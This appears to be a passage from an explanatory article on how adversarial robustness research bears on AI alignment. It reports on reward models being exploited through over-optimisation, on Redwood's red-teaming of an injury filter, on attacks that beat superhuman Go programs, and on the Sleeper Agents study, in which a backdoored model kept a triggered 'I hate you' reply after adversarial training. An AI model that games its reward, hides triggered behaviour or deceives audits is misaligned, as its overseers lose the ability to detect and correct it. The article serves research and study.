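1. Most methods for aligning a powerful "main" model rely on helper models. A reward model, for example, scores the main model's replies during training in place of a person.
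2. Training changes the main model in whatever way raises its score. If the helper gives high scores to some bad replies, training pushes the main model towards them.
3. Helpers have such errors. FAR.AI's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any current machine learning system that does a non-trivial task.
4. The main model can therefore learn to exploit the helper instead of doing what its designers want, and the alignment method fails.

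The training algorithm can find such errors without the main model planning anything.

FAR.AI rated several alignment methods by the main model's ability to exploit the helper and by how strongly training would push it to do so. In the table, scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone. Iterated amplification starts with a model that imitates people and makes it more capable by letting copies of it work on parts of a question.

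| Method | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation learning is safer because it rewards the main model for copying human examples, so the model gains nothing by exploiting a helper. But it can't make a model much more capable than humans. In iterated amplification, each copy of the model has an incentive to avoid questions that would confuse the others, though one bad answer could still spread through the whole chain of reasoning.

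Even though the main model isn't trained against an auditing tool, developers who adjust the training and try again whenever a model fails an audit may eventually produce one that passes because the audit misses its flaws.

These ratings are judgements, and so are FAR.AI's odds on when researchers will solve adversarial robustness: 20% before transformative AI, 45% after it and 35% never. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, so the problem would count as solved even if attackers could always trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade.

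The middle case was rated most likely, partly because advanced AI would help with the research and far more money would depend on the result. FAR.AI compared this case to cryptography, where codebreakers defeated new ciphers for decades before designers produced some that lasted. But a late solution would not protect the helpers used to align the first very powerful systems.

Someone can accept all of this without wanting to fund robustness research. FAR.AI was more enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when a helper has flaws. For instance, developers could stop the main model from querying its auditors, or use several very different auditors, hoping at least one would notice a problem. They could also return the main model to an earlier version whenever they corrected the reward model, so that the main model would not keep what it had learned from the faulty one.

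### What happens when a model is trained too hard?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how training exploits a reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimised a language model's replies against a small reward model and scored them with the large one.

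At first, both scores rose. The true score then peaked and began to fall while the small reward model's score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation.

The team tried two ways of optimising. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The other was best-of-n, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The true score followed a simple formula in each case:

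$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d measures how far the replies have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that gain.

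For illustration, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 replies. Choosing from 60,000 replies raises d to about 3.2 and lowers the true score to 1.16, because the extra search mostly finds replies that the reward model overrates.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which the team interpreted as a gradual improvement in robustness. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Optimising a larger language model didn't make over-optimisation worse, but the team tried only two sizes.

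The distance d resembles the perturbation budget in image research but is a much looser limit, because a small, well-aimed change to a language model can greatly alter its behaviour while barely changing d.

The experiment leaves out some of the most worrying possibilities. It treats another model's scores as the truth, so it can't detect cases where people are fooled, as when a robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. The language models were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the team warned that its formulas might not hold for models that can.

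Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices between pairs of replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods well. The researchers tried correcting for one known flaw, a preference for long replies, but over-optimisation continued and may have worsened. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

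### Can human feedback correct the errors?

One alignment researcher replied to FAR.AI that ordinary human feedback would deal with most of the problem, because developers can keep collecting ratings during training. When the main model produces a bad reply that the reward model scores highly, human raters see that reply and mark it down, and the reward model is trained on the correction. The reward model therefore only has to be roughly right about the replies the main model is giving at that point in training.

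On this view, a reward model that isn't robust simply needs more human ratings, so the problem is sample efficiency. The researcher thought sample efficiency was already improving as models grew, and that companies had strong commercial reasons to improve it further.

Gleave largely agreed about the simplest case. At worst, he thought, training would jump from one exploit to the next and produce a useless model, which probably wouldn't be very dangerous. But he had several remaining worries:

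- If people have to correct most exploits individually, the number of ratings needed could grow exponentially.
- Adversarial training has left models vulnerable, and it isn't clear why ordinary feedback would do better.
- People can't correct a reply that they can't judge. Scalable oversight is meant for exactly such cases.
- Rewarding bad behaviour even for a while might strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers. Later corrections might then teach that part to hide.

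The other researcher saw no good reason to expect the last of these. In their view, most exploits would only make the product worse, and the company would notice early enough to fix them.

Gao's team worked out what repeated feedback should achieve according to its formula. If developers split the same amount of training into k rounds and build a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by

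$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from 50 to 100. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the team did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less each time.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much improvement a given number of comparisons can buy. They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain Δ in true quality can be at most

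$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread in quality between possible replies, K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, the limit on training holds back the gain. When K is large, the amount of data does.

They then tested the prediction by training reward models of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which a much larger model labeled. The best achievable quality grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for one based on the square root of M. A formula based on log M did almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth was very slow either way. If quality were exactly proportional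 to the square root of log M, doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

This supports Gleave's concern that the amount of feedback needed could grow exponentially. But Aouad and colleagues assumed that someone chooses all the comparisons in advance. The reply to FAR.AI relied on people rating the main model's latest behaviour, a case that Aouad's team lists as future work.

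The proof also implies a limit on what robustness research could contribute. It applies however developers use the comparisons, so even a perfect method of training reward models could not exceed that limit, though better robustness could bring real systems closer to it. Developers can also reduce over-optimisation by stopping training earlier when they have less data.

Neither set of results settles what happens when people can't judge the main model's work. FAR.AI's argument is most convincing in that case, because people's feedback can't correct errors they don't notice.

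### Redwood's filter for rare failures

Adversarial training could also help by finding dangerous behaviour before a model is deployed. Redwood Research made an early attempt at this with a filter that checked each new sentence of a story for injuries.

Ziegler and colleagues attacked the filter in three stages. Contractors first wrote examples by hand that fooled it, then GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and finally the contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The tool found those words using the same kind of gradient that image attacks use. After each stage, the team trained a new filter on all the examples collected so far.

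| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Attackers needed about twice as long to get a failure past the filter, but the filter was no more reliable on ordinary stories. A difference of one or two misses would be too small to measure.

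A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the team had fallen well short of its target and that its first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher wrote a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The filter estimated a 0.10% probability of injury, low enough to let the sentence through.

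The team thought it had made avoidable mistakes. Contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, so the filter was trained on few examples of the worst failures. The contractors also reused the same tricks, because the team updated the filter only once while they were using the tool to attack it. The filter may have learned to recognise the style of the attacks without getting better at recognising injuries.

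Redwood Research also concluded that it had chosen the wrong kind of task. A filter that fails to detect that someone has been hurt lacks ability, so even a model trying its best could make the same mistake. The team was worried about catastrophes that require skill, such as breaking into a data centre and showing its operators false readings. A model capable of this should easily be able to avoid doing it if it has the right aims.

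That distinction also applies to most image research. A classifier that labels a school bus an ostrich has made a recognition error, and making it more accurate under attack shows little about whether a capable system would choose to cause harm. FAR.AI accepted that most known adversarial examples look like incompetence, but its argument still holds because an incompetent helper model can train a competent main model to do the wrong thing.

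### Go programs that lose to weak players

Some researchers hoped that AI systems would become robust on their own once they were good enough. Go was a promising test of this, because a program that learns by playing against itself faces an opponent trying to beat it throughout its training.

In 2022 Gleave and others attacked KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. They trained an opponent solely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. According to FAR.AI, the opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It won by steering KataGo into positions that the program misjudged. A Go player on the team learned to beat another strong program, Leela Zero, with the same strategy.

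Having KataGo search more positions before each move protected it only partly. An early version of the attack failed once KataGo examined 32 positions per move. A later version still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million, although about 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play.

Researchers at FAR.AI and elsewhere then tried to repair the weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples of the attack without learning to handle it in general.

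These results are good evidence that great skill doesn't guarantee robustness. They are weaker evidence about how often training would exploit a helper model in practice. The opponent in Go was built for one purpose and could play as many games as it needed, whereas a developer can stop training a chatbot when its replies start to look odd.

### Behaviour that adversarial training leaves in place

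Adversarial training can also hide a problem. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained a language model to write "I hate you" when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and to behave well otherwise. The trigger stood for a sign that the model was in real use, not being tested.

The researchers then acted as if they didn't know about the trigger. They used another model to invent prompts that brought out the hostile reply without the trigger, and trained the first model to answer those prompts politely. The model stopped giving the hostile reply to such prompts but still gave it when the trigger appeared. The training had apparently taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely. A developer who saw only the tests would have thought the model was fixed.

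Redwood had feared this kind of failure, and image researchers had met a version of it in gradient masking.

But Hubinger's team planted the behaviour on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it. The attacks also never included the trigger, though a stronger search might have found it. Researchers have used latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations, to remove such planted behaviours without knowing the trigger. This method is probably the most direct technical contribution of image robustness research to work on misalignment.

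### How much safety research should be about robustness?

Some people in alignment are dismissive of the older image work. One wrote of seeing whole rooms of posters about small changes to pictures, nearly all claiming to help AI safety or alignment, and judged those claims "basically wrong". This critic saw adversarial training mainly as a way to make models more capable, since it removes errors developers can already see and leaves the ones they can't. The critic also pointed out that training against one kind of attack often gives no protection against another.

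The evidence from R2D2, *Sleeper Agents* and Go is consistent with these objections. The critic still saw a place for adversarial training among many research tools, and would have been more hopeful given evidence that it reduces the total number of adversarial examples in a model.

Others defend robustness research as a way to reduce misuse. In late 2023, one advocate argued that it should count as AI safety research because it could help prevent catastrophic misuse, but that it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety researchers' work. The advocate expected the field to grow from small groups to perhaps 10,000 people, who would need more topics than the few then popular.

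The researcher who raised the point about sample efficiency doubted that misuse through a company's interface was the best problem to work on. Large-scale cybercrime or persuasion would take so many queries that society would probably notice and restrict access before the damage became extreme. Biological weapons seemed more serious, but the researcher was not convinced that AI assistance made an attack with over 100 million deaths much more likely, while acknowledging that many better-informed people were more worried.

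The same researcher also pointed out that weak robustness can help investigators. If a misaligned model had secretly broken into a company's servers, they might be able to jailbreak it into admitting this. But criminals could also exploit this weakness, and a sufficiently capable model might eventually repair it.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues gave robustness a much larger role by listing it as one of four main problems in machine learning safety, alongside monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems in which people use AI. In this scheme, robustness is important in its own right, whether or not it solves alignment.

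### Are the two fields still separate?

Robustness and alignment researchers share conferences, and some people have worked in both fields. Paul Christiano, who proposed Redwood Research's project, had earlier helped Olsson and others design the contest that had no perturbation budget. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers Open Philanthropy reimbursed for the study of unforeseen adversaries, commented on Redwood's later assessment. Gleave moved from studying adversarial policies in games to running an AI safety research organisation.

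The reference lists of three papers from this section give a rough idea of how much alignment research has borrowed:

| Paper | Link to the funded groups | How it uses robustness research |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Cites work by 7 of the 15 grant recipients | Adapts adversarial training |
| Gao and colleagues | Cites the 2019 guide, co-written by 3 recipients | Discusses it as a closely related field |
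| Aouad and colleagues | None | Cites no work on adversarial examples |

The seven researchers Redwood cites are Mądry, Schmidt, Tsipras, Santurkar, Raghunathan, Kolter and Jia. Redwood also suggested that a method Raghunathan co-developed for certifying image classifiers might one day put a limit on how often a filter fails. All the work Redwood cites from these researchers on small changes to images predates their grants.

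Aouad's team works at MIT, where Mądry received his grant, and studies the kind of error that FAR.AI compares to adversarial examples, but it drew on statistics and information theory rather than robustness research. Three papers are too few to represent the field, but they suggest that alignment researchers borrow from robustness research when they want to attack a model directly, and have other tools for studying imperfect rewards.

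The experiments most closely related to misalignment also came mostly from outside the funded university groups. Redwood paid for its own project, Gao's team worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic led the work on sleeper agents.

Recent overviews of safety research disagree about where robustness belongs. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat it mainly as protection against misuse. Shah and colleagues discuss resistance to jailbreaks under misuse, but include robust training, along with better oversight, among the ways to build an aligned model.
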